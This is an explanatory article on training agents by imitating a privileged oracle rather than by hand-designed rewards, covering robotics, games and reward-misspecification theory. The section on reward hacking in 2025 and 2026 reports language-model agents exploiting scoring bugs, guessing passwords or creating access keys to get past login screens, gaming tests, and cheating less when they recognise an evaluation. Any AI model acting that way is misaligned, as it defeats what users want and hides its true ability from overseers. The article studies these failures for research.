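# Imitating a privileged oracle instead of hand-designing rewards: when it works and what it costs

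## What does it mean to imitate a privileged oracle?

Imitating a privileged oracle is a method for training agents that must act on incomplete information, such as robots and game-playing programs. During training, a second decision-maker, called the oracle, has privileged information that the agent will never have in use, such as the full map of a building or the exact position of every object on a table. The oracle supplies the action it would take in each situation, and the agent, or student, is trained by supervised learning to produce the same action from the more limited information it does have. After training, the student acts alone. Many researchers call the oracle a "teacher" or "expert". In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) call the method privileged expert distillation and note that it is also known as teacher-student learning or "learning by cheating".

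The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error and receives a numerical reward for how well it did. Somebody has to write that reward, and if it is badly written, the agent learns the wrong behaviour. An agent that copies an oracle avoids this trial and error, but we still need a way to obtain the oracle.

### Decisions in sequence

In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situations it meets later. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the standard model, the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which includes everything that matters for the next choice. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, often partly at random, and the agent receives a number called the reward. "Markov"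 means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

An episode is one run from start to finish, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in it. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A policy is judged by its return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A policy that looks only one step ahead can do very badly over a whole episode. In Santana's example, a rabbit on a two-by-two grid reaches a carrot for 10 points, then steps west into a hazard and loses 100.

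### Partial observation and belief

Most real agents receive observations that carry only part of the state. For example, a single camera image does not show how fast a robot is moving, and one object can hide another. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) formally models this case by adding to the model above a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state.

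Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain the difficulty with a robot lost in an office building. Its turns sometimes overshoot, and to its sensors a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. It might be almost certain that it stands in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, with a small chance of the fifth. If its policy used only the latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks alike. It needs memory, and the most economical form of memory is the belief: a probability for every possible state, given everything observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

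b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, O(o | s′, a) is the probability of the observation in s′, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Once the agent has computed its belief correctly, no further detail about its past would help it to act better.

A small example from the same work illustrates the update. Four cells lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent starts in one of the three ordinary cells with equal probability. It moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four cells, because from the second cell it would probably have reached the goal. It moves east again, still without seeing the goal, and the belief becomes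 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has never observed its position, but it can infer that it is probably at the eastern end. An oracle in this problem would have the cell number.

Uncertainty also changes which actions are worth taking. The lost robot may benefit from stopping to read a sign, even though that brings it no closer to its destination. An oracle with the floor plan and its own coordinates doesn't need signs, so it never demonstrates reading one.

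### Learning from a reward and learning from an oracle

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]. The agent acts, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards actions associated with high returns. The reward measures how good a result was but doesn't show which action would have been better, so the agent has to find that out by trying. In a long task, it may try for a very long time before it gets a good result.

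Imitation replaces this search with prediction. In its basic form the training data consist of pairs: what the student had observed up to some moment, and what the oracle would do at that moment. Training then lowers the average of

ℓ( π_student(observations so far), π_oracle(true state) )

where ℓ measures how far apart the two actions are. The two policies have different inputs, and from that difference come both the usefulness of the method and much of its trouble.

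*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) argues that expert demonstrations are useful even when a clear reward exists, because they reduce the exploration a student needs. It cites a theoretical result in which imitation needs exponentially fewer samples than trial and error, though only in favourable cases. The argument for demonstrations is stronger when the reward is hard to write down, as in driving or tying knots. Osa and colleagues also warn that imitation differs from ordinary supervised learning because the student's actions affect what it observes next.

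Inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning are related methods that differ from both imitating an oracle and hand-designing a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations and then searches for a policy that does well on it. Preference learning starts from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better.

Santana describes the oracle as a source of supervision that one can query for the correct action in a given state without knowing how it works inside. This definition covers a human operator, a scripted controller and an already trained policy. The last two matter most for privileged imitation because a program can read a simulator's variables directly and label millions of situations.

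### A humanoid robot from training to use

*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) used the method to teach a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk back and forth between two tables, putting down one object and picking up another at each. All the training took place in simulation, in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers trained the oracle by reinforcement learning. At every step it received 226 numbers, including the exact positions of the objects and tables relative to the robot. It needed no images, so the simulator could skip the slow step of rendering them. The reward had 36 terms, which the researchers wrote and weighted by hand.

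In the second stage the student learned to predict the oracle's commands. It received a small colour image from the robot's camera and 113 numbers about the robot's own body. The oracle's 226 numbers included these, so the other 113 were privileged.

| Input at each step | Oracle | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Body and arm joints, rotation speed, direction of gravity, recent commands | yes | yes |
| Finger joints and fingertip forces | yes | no |
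| Speed of the body through space | yes | no |
| Positions of objects, tables and targets | yes | no |
| Current stage of the chore | yes | no |
| Camera image | no | yes |

The training loss was the squared difference between the student's commands and the oracle's. The oracle controlled half of the simulated scenes, and the student controlled the rest while the oracle still supplied the target commands, as in the DAgger algorithm. When Xue and colleagues let the oracle control every scene, the loss fell quickly, but the student could not correct its own mistakes.

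The student ran on the real robot without the oracle, the reward or the simulator's record of object positions. The robot completed 54 of 59 consecutive trials, at 20.2 seconds a cycle. A human operator with more than 1,000 hours of practice at steering the same robot model succeeded every time but took 21.4 seconds a cycle, and one with about an hour of practice succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts. This result covers one chore on one type of robot, but it shows that a camera image can replace a good deal of privileged information.

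Other projects vary the second stage. In *PTLD* (2026), which is about robot hands with a sense of touch, the student may learn to match the oracle's internal representation of the situation instead of its actions. In *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), the student's training loss mixes imitation with reinforcement learning, and the weight on reinforcement learning rises to 0.9 by the end, so much of the later training is not imitation.

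Another option is to keep the oracle and supply its missing inputs. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (Shcherba, Abel and colleagues, 2026) leaves the oracle unchanged and trains a network only to estimate those inputs from camera images. On a task in which a robot hand turns a cube, this succeeded 79 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent for the best student that learned to go from images to actions. A student trained to copy the oracle from the true state also failed, so poor perception does not explain the gap. However, the students in this comparison learned only from recordings of the oracle's own episodes. The result therefore counts against that kind of copying, but does not show how a student trained as in *VIRAL* would have done.

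### A short history

The idea is older than its present use in robotics. In the 1990s, planners already solved partially observed problems as if the state were visible, then used the solution as a starting point for a policy that could not see the state. Song and colleagues cite Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, for this shortcut. It was useful because finding the best policy for a POMDP is intractable in the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used the shortcut to produce training data. They trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. from features of the screen image, with a planner as its oracle. The planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the effects of future actions exactly. Choudhury, Kapoor and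 colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, called such a planner a "clairvoyant oracle". Theirs knew the whole map of a world that the student, a robot with a limited travel budget, had to explore. They also named the central difficulty, the information mismatch between oracle and student. Around 2020 the two-stage scheme spread to self-driving cars and legged robots, usually with a trained policy as the oracle. By 2026 it was also used for language models, where a model that has been shown the answer to a question can act as the oracle for the same model without the answer.

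### Three costs

Imitating an oracle has its own problems, and three of them recur. One is that mistakes compound. In the Mario experiments, the planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a student trained only on the planner's games had no example of what to do when it was right up against one. When a small error put it there, it often got stuck, and training on more of the planner's games did not help.

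Another problem is that the student lacks information the demonstrator has. Osa and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator who walks around an obstacle that the robot cannot sense. The robot learns to make the detour even when nothing is in the way. More data of the same kind will not fix this, because the robot's input still won't show whether the obstacle is there.

The third drawback is that a student that copies the oracle perfectly also copies its faults, because the training loss treats the oracle's actions as correct. An oracle trained with a reward may have learned the behaviour that imitation was meant to avoid. Xue and colleagues report that detailed hand-written rewards can push a policy towards exploiting errors in the simulator, and imitation gives the student no way to distinguish these exploits from real skill.

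## How does a hand-written reward go wrong, and what does imitation avoid?

A training reward must be a number that a program can compute while the agent acts, and what designers want seldom comes in that form. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being. Nobody can measure well-being after every video, so engineers count clicks or minutes watched instead. Researchers call such a substitute a proxy reward, and what the designer actually wants the true reward. Designers also use proxies to make learning easier, especially in long tasks where success is rare at first.

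*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy reward misspecified if it ranks outcomes differently from the true reward. Misspecification may do no harm. Reward hacking is the harmful case, in which training raises the proxy reward while the agent does worse at what the designer wants.

### How the two rewards come apart

Most tasks have several conflicting aims, and the usual reward is a weighted sum of them, as in the 36-term reward that Xue and colleagues wrote for their humanoid robot. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, because hard acceleration burns fuel. If the reward includes both aims but puts too little weight on acceleration, an agent that controls cars will burn too much fuel to save a few seconds.

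A reward can also omit something that matters. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets pandemic restrictions and is rewarded for their effects on health and the economy, with no term for their political cost. Training gives the agent no reason to limit that cost, so it can accept a large political cost for even a small gain in the other terms.

Shaping terms, the small rewards a designer adds for progress towards the real goal, cause a different problem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) recalls a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Suppose a power-up earns 1 point and reappears every 5 steps, while finishing the race earns 100 points. A boat that stays beside the power-up for 1,000 steps earns 200 points, so the best policy is never to finish the race.

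Finally, a designer may choose the right goal but measure it badly. A city that can afford to monitor traffic speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets. Skalse and colleagues also mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so the reward model wrongly scored the grasp as successful.

### A definition of a hackable proxy

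Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if that set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, which means that raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

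Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. But a proxy that gives 1 each for only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply picks a set of rooms to clean. Whenever one set scores higher than another on this proxy, its true reward is at least as high. Roughly, it is safe to leave things out of the proxy if together they matter no more than any single thing included.

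The second proxy also fails if the robot can randomise. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that in any finite environment, if we consider all policies, including those that randomise, two non-constant rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and some small change in behaviour will raise one such sum and lower another unless one is a rescaled version of the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

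Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it misorders even one pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. The theorem therefore shows that almost no proxy is safe by construction, but finding out how often hacking happens takes experiments.

### Stronger learners and falling true reward

Pan and colleagues ran an early systematic set of these experiments, training agents on a proxy and then scoring them on a true reward the agents had never received. The four simulations were highway traffic, in which the agent controlled a few cars among many human-like drivers; pandemic policy for a population modelled on Austin, Texas; insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes; and the Atari game Riverraid. The table lists their nine proxies and what happened as the agent's neural network grew.

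| Simulation | Change from true reward to proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too little penalty on acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too little penalty on lane changes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | too little weight on health | no | no |
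| Pandemic | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid | a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk in place of cost | yes | no |

Network size, the main measure of capability, varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the change came suddenly at a certain size, a pattern Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

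The clearest transition happened where a side road joined a highway. The true reward penalised long commutes, while the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped it on the side road, so the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the passengers in the stopped car went nowhere.

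Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. In Riverraid, longer training on the smoothness proxy first raised both rewards, then lowered the true one. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, more accurate infection data had a similar but slight effect.

Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger pandemic networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage from acting before people see much illness. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, which is worse only for someone who cares more about cost than risk. The traffic results don't have this problem, since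 nobody wants a car that never joins the road.

A sudden transition is hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they report scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing scores 50 per cent.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models working as agents, often on programming tasks with automatic tests as the proxy. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code instead of solving the problem. The same models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they could tell what users wanted. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints figures from METR's tests in which models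 hacked the reward in 80 per cent of runs. The rate was still 80 per cent when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95 per cent when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the most detailed account of this problem from inside a laboratory. Part of their training used reinforcement learning on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. A small fraction of these tasks opened on a login screen but gave no password. Models that guessed common passwords, or created new access keys to get round the screen, earned more reward. Anthropic then tested its models on other tasks without that fault in training, and every production model tried to find or guess credentials every time it met a login screen. An audit found that about half of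 the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. Anthropic removed them from future training runs until it could improve them.

Anthropic tested its environments for exploits before using them, but partly with older models that were too weak to find the exploits that mattered. Pan and colleagues had run into the same difficulty in their small simulations.

Training can also reward something that looks harmless. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers that used "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem that used neither word. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative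 rate without those instructions.

Rates of reward hacking differ greatly between models and tests. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests of single features and used hidden tests that combined those features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up, which made the model's ability hard to measure. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the length of task it could complete half the time was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

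It is not clear that more capable models cheat more often. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in smaller models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model in its analysis of cyber tests sometimes attempted to cheat, with no clear trend by capability. So the pattern Pan and colleagues found doesn't carry over simply to language models, perhaps because developers now train models against hacking as well as making them stronger. Anthropic found that cheating earned a reward in about 0.06 per cent of Mythos 5.1's episodes on a large set of coding tasks in training, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were much more common, occurring in roughly 20 per cent or more of episodes on the tasks Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models.

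*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 6 December that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In a quick outside test, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found an average cheating rate of about 10 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising tests.

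### What changes when the student copies

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that leads to a high reward, so trial and error can discover exploits as well as good strategies that nobody showed the agent. If the agent guesses a password to get past a login screen and is then rewarded on the task, training makes it more likely to guess passwords again.

Imitation does not reinforce an action for its results, because its loss does not depend on what happens after the action. If the oracle in the traffic simulation merges normally, a student that stops on the side road has a high loss, however fast the other cars go. If a student guesses a password by accident and gets in, the success does not reinforce the guess, and the loss still pushes the student towards what the oracle would have done. Training therefore does not search for exploits that the oracle never shows. Skalse and colleagues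 list imitation among the possible alternatives to optimising a reward.

The imitation loss is also a proxy, since no designer wants low prediction error for its own sake. But if the student can see enough to copy the oracle exactly, a perfect score means behaving like the oracle. We can watch the oracle before training the student, whereas the policy that maximizes a hand-written reward may be one that nobody has ever seen.

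Imitation does not protect the student from the oracle's habits. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for supervised training of GPT-5.5, and it describes a loop in which models learn to use these words from earlier models' answers. Imitation can therefore pass the effects of a bad reward to a student that never receives that reward.

### A guarantee for every reward at once

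If the student behaves almost exactly like the oracle, it must do almost as well by any standard. To make this precise, let τ be a trajectory, meaning the full record of states and actions in one episode. Let P_S(τ) and P_O(τ) be the probabilities of that record when the student and the oracle act. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ Σ_τ | P_S(τ) − P_O(τ) |

The distance d is the largest difference between an event's probability under one policy and its probability under the other. If d is 0.03, the probability of anything that can happen in an episode differs by at most 3 percentage points between the two policies.

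Now take any reward at all, scaled so that the return R(τ) of a whole episode lies between 0 and 1. The difference in expected return is

J(student) − J(oracle) = Σ_τ [ P_S(τ) − P_O(τ) ] · R(τ)

Only trajectories that are likelier under the student add to this sum. Since R(τ) is never more than 1, they add at most the total by which P_S exceeds P_O on those trajectories. That total is d, because both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the excess on one side must equal the shortfall on the other. The same argument with the policies exchanged shows that the student can't be worse by more than d either. So

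| J(student) − J(oracle) | ≤ d

The derivation doesn't depend on what R rewards, so the bound holds for every reward at once, including the true one, even if nobody can write it down. If d is 0.03 and the oracle drops a cup in 1 per cent of episodes, the student drops one in at most 4 per cent. The rates of collisions, late finishes and kinds of damage that the designer never thought to list can also each rise by at most 3 percentage points. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, so that the return can reach the number of steps T, the bound becomes T · d.

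A proxy that correlates with the true reward gives no such protection. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours. For 999 of them, the proxy and the true reward are equal, spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The last is an exploit with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The correlation across all 1,000 is still above 0.99, because a single behaviour has little effect on it, but a search for the highest proxy reward will select the exploit.

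Pan and colleagues checked this in their simulations. They measured the correlation over 30 episodes, once for a policy from the first 1 per cent of training and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. It was lower for the later policy but usually still high, and hacking happened anyway, so a strong positive correlation did not rule hacking out. Correlation did give some warning, since the pairs with negative correlation showed the most hacking and some very highly correlated pairs showed none.

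Some reward-based training has part of the same guarantee. Wang and colleagues describe the standard way of training a language model on human preferences, which maximises a learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. Pinsker's inequality shows that d is at most the square root of half this divergence. A divergence of 0.02 therefore keeps d at or below 0.1, and the model's return under any reward stays within 0.1 of the reference model's. At a divergence of 2, the limit on d is 1, which is no constraint because d can never exceed 1.

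### Where the guarantee is weak

The bound is relative to the oracle's return, not the best possible policy's, so the oracle has to be good enough already. If the oracle's true return is 0.3, a student with d = 0.05 gets between 0.25 and 0.35. Skalse and colleagues note that supporters of learned rewards want them so that a system can exceed human performance, and close imitation of a person gives that up.

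There is also no guarantee that d is small, because compounding mistakes and missing information can each make it large. The trajectory must also include everything the true reward depends on, including what the student can't see. For example, comparing only camera images could miss a cup that breaks out of view.

Robots raise a further problem because their commands are continuous numbers. Suppose the student and the oracle each give one definite command in every situation, and their commands always differ in the sixth decimal place. An observer would see no difference, but the two never produce exactly the same trajectory, so d is 1 and the bound is uninformative. We can fix this by considering only rewards that change little when the movement changes little, or by comparing coarse events such as "the cup fell", but in either case the bound no longer covers every reward.

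A low training loss may not mean a small d in use either. Rogero describes image classifiers that learned, by ordinary supervised training, to detect pneumonia in chest scans. They relied partly on recognising scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and they performed much worse on unfamiliar scans. A student can likewise predict its oracle's actions from a coincidental correlation, and the error will show only when that correlation no longer holds.

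## Where does the oracle come from, and how much reward design is left in it?

A student that copies closely does about as well as its oracle, so the oracle must already do what the designer wants. Researchers in robotics and games use four main kinds of oracle.

| Oracle | What it sees | Main cost | Can it label any situation the student reaches? | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the full map | every obstacle and surface | a new plan for each label | yes, in simulation | a formula for cost or coverage |
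| Game planner | hidden cards and items | many simulated continuations for each move | yes, but slower than normal play | winning, plus a way to score unfinished games |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | the simulator's variables | billions of training steps, once | yes, almost instantly, but less reliably in unfamiliar situations | a weighted sum of reward terms |
| Person | whatever they can see or know | their time, for every label | in principle, but slowly | nothing written down |

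Only the person works without a written objective. For the other three, somebody still has to decide what counts as good.

### Planners with the full map

Choudhury and colleagues built their clairvoyant oracle for a robot, such as a drone with a depth camera, that has to map a place it has never seen. The robot can look around from any of a fixed set of points, up to 300 in their tests, but the distance it can travel is limited. Its objective is coverage, the fraction of the scene's surfaces it has seen by the end.

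Without the map, the robot's belief would have to include every possible map. Even a grid of 100 cells, each full or empty, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible maps, too many for a program to track individually when planning.

With the map, a simulator can compute exactly what the camera would see from each point, so the planner only has to choose which points to visit. This choice is still NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But another visit never reduces coverage, and a given point adds less as the robot sees more. For objectives with these two properties, a greedy planner that always picks the point adding the most coverage is guaranteed to get close to the best result. That guarantee fails under a travel limit, because the planner may use up the limit on one distant point. The oracle therefore picks the point with the most new coverage per unit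 of extra travel, reorders the route to shorten it, and repeats until it reaches the limit.

The student learns to predict the oracle's scores instead of its actions. For each training example, a mixture of student and oracle explores a sample map up to a random step. The program then tries one possible next point, lets the oracle complete the route, and records

Q(s, φ, a) = R(s, φ, a) + V(s′, φ)

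where φ is the map, s is the list of points visited so far, R is the coverage gained at once by going to point a, and V is the coverage the oracle gains afterwards from the new situation s′. The student doesn't receive φ. It predicts Q from the partial map the robot has built, and in use the robot goes to the point with the highest prediction.

If travel is free, the student needs to predict only R. Choudhury and colleagues proved that a policy that correctly averages R over its belief and always picks the highest average gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best coverage possible for any policy that can't see the map. A trained student can fall short of this because it makes prediction errors.

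They trained students on 100 maps of each kind, tested them on 10, and compared the students with five hand-written formulas for choosing the most informative next point. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for coverage and includes the highest-scoring formula in each case.

| Type of map | Free travel: student | Free travel: best formula | Limited travel: student | Limited travel: best formula |
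|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly scattered discs | 0.58–0.61 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.54–0.59 | 0.54–0.59 |
| Rectangular blocks | 0.43–0.53 | 0.35–0.44 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Bookshelves and tables | 0.14–0.31 | 0.01–0.22 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.01–0.22 |
| Construction site | 0.14–0.20 | 0.01–0.12 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.01–0.12 |
| Office desk and chairs | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.48–0.63 |

The student did better on most maps, but many of the intervals overlap. Its lead was usually smaller when travel was limited, because it then has to predict gains far into the future, which is harder. It had no advantage on the scattered discs, because seeing one disc gives no clue to where the others are. A student trained in simulated offices also did well on depth scans of a real office, where it circled the desk while the best formula got stuck.

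*Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to path planning. To find a path for a helicopter, a program grows a tree of possible movements from the start and checks each one for collisions. The checks take most of the time, so planning speed depends heavily on the heuristic, the rule for choosing which branch to extend next. The privileged information is already in the computer, but the helicopter has no time to examine it all in flight. In training there is time, so the oracle works backwards from the goal to find how many steps remain from every point. The student learns to predict that number from a few quick measurements, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle found so far.

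| Search method | Helicopter in a canyon | Small drone among no-fly zones |
|---|---|---|
| A*, a standard method | 2,531 points, 7,000 ms | 1,910 points, no path after 1,000 ms |
| Greedy search | 142 points, 500 ms | 661 points, 400 ms |
| Student | 18 points, 100 ms | 180 points, 120 ms |

The 70-fold speed-up over A* overstates the student's advantage, because A* also tries to keep the path short, while the student accepts any path without a collision. Against greedy search, which is a fairer comparison, the student was about five times faster in the canyon and three times faster among the no-fly zones. These are single examples, but in wider tests on two-dimensional maps the student searched less than the other methods in all but one type of environment. A real drone also ran the student on board to replan in flight.

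Both tasks suit this kind of oracle because actions that make progress also reveal more of the map. Choudhury and colleagues describe a task that doesn't suit it, in which a robot has to find the door in a dark room and could turn on the light first. The oracle never demonstrates turning on the light, just as it never demonstrates using the sign that could help the lost robot.

### Planners that see hidden cards

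*Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (Boney, Ilin and colleagues, 2022) uses a planner as the oracle for two video games. In Clash Royale, two players play cards to send troops onto a board, and neither sees the other's hand. In Pommerman, four players lay bombs and collect bonuses, some hidden inside walls.

A common way to plan in such games is to fill in the hidden facts at random many times and plan for each version. These two game engines don't allow that, so Boney and colleagues let the planner see the full game state. Before each move, it simulates possible continuations, choosing moves for all the players, and returns more often to moves that have led to wins. Ordinary tree search records little beyond the first few moves, because a single step of Clash Royale can have 66,049 combinations of moves and almost every position is new. Their planner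 records every position to a fixed depth, which helped it find good sequences of moves.

The objective is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. But a search that stops mid-game also needs a way to score unfinished positions. In Clash Royale, the planner simulates the rest of the current fighting with no new cards, then applies the game's rule for deciding the winner. In Pommerman, it uses the game's reward unchanged, although Boney and colleagues also blocked moves that lead straight into walls or flames.

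The student chose the moves during training, and the planner labelled each position it reached. In Pommerman, the planner won 51.3 per cent of 400 games against three copies of a rule-based program. After 500 training games, the student won 23.3 per cent, more than the rule-based program won against copies of itself. Some of the drop may come from the hidden bonuses, and some may come from the student having to move immediately, while the planner runs 100 simulations before every move. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

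In Clash Royale, a student trained on 300 battles beat a program trained on 76 million frames of games between skilled human players. The student probably had an advantage because it trained with one fixed set of eight beginner cards, while the human players had used many sets.

### Policies trained on the simulator's state

For legged robots, the usual oracle is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reviews early work on four-legged robots in which the oracle had exact measurements of the robot and the ground, while the student had only a history of the robot's own sensor readings. The student crossed rough ground better than conventional controllers. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a simulator can also supply contact forces, the positions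 of objects and the settings that generated the scene.

Training such an oracle takes a lot of simulation. The one in *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) was trained in 4,096 simulated environments at once, for 50,000 rounds of 24 steps per environment, or about 4.9 billion steps. After that, each label needs only one quick calculation. In *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024), for example, the student controls the robot while an oracle with access to the ground's friction and contact forces labels every step. Such an oracle may give bad labels in situations unlike those it was trained in, whereas a planner works out each answer afresh.

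Most of these oracles run only in simulation, but *PTLD* describes one that controlled a real robot hand. Four depth cameras gave it the object's position, and the researchers recorded about three hours of handling for each touch-only student. On a cube, the student did better than its oracle, which the researchers attribute to errors that built up in the camera tracking. Privileged information from real sensors can therefore be worse than the information the student already has.

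### People with better information

A person can also be an oracle, for example an operator who stands beside a robot and sees what its camera misses. Nobody has to write down the operator's goal. But a robot that makes 20 decisions a second produces 72,000 situations an hour, far too many for one person to label. Some skills are also hard to demonstrate at all. *PTLD* notes that remote control of a many-fingered hand is unreliable for delicate jobs such as using a screwdriver.

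Designers still have to choose which people to copy. The Clash Royale program that learned from people used only games by players above a certain rank. Those players were skilled, but they had no privileged information because they could not see hidden cards either.

### The reward inside the oracle

Even a shortest-path planner has a cost function, and it can be wrong in the same way as a reward. Suppose a robot can reach a room by a 10-metre route past some stairs or a 14-metre route that avoids them. If the cost is distance alone, the oracle goes past the stairs, and so will the student. To change this, the designer has to add a penalty worth more than 4 metres, which means weighing the risk of a fall against a delay. Choudhury and colleagues made similar choices for their helicopter when they required a minimum distance from obstacles and ignored the length of the path.

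Oracles trained by reinforcement learning usually need many more such choices. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GenPO++*, trained a robot hand to turn a nut on a bolt. Their oracle received 97 privileged numbers, including the nut's angle, and practised for 3 billion steps with this reward:

| What the term measures | Weight (negative for a penalty) |
|---|---|
| Rotation | 6.0 |
| Proximity | 2.0 |
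| Height of the point cloud | −1.0 |
| Difference in pose | −0.5 |
| Large rotations | −0.3 |
| Torque | −0.1 |
| Work | −0.01 |

Only the first term directly concerns turning the nut. The others shape how the hand turns it, for instance by discouraging force and wasted effort. The weights don't show which terms matter most, because they multiply quantities in different units.

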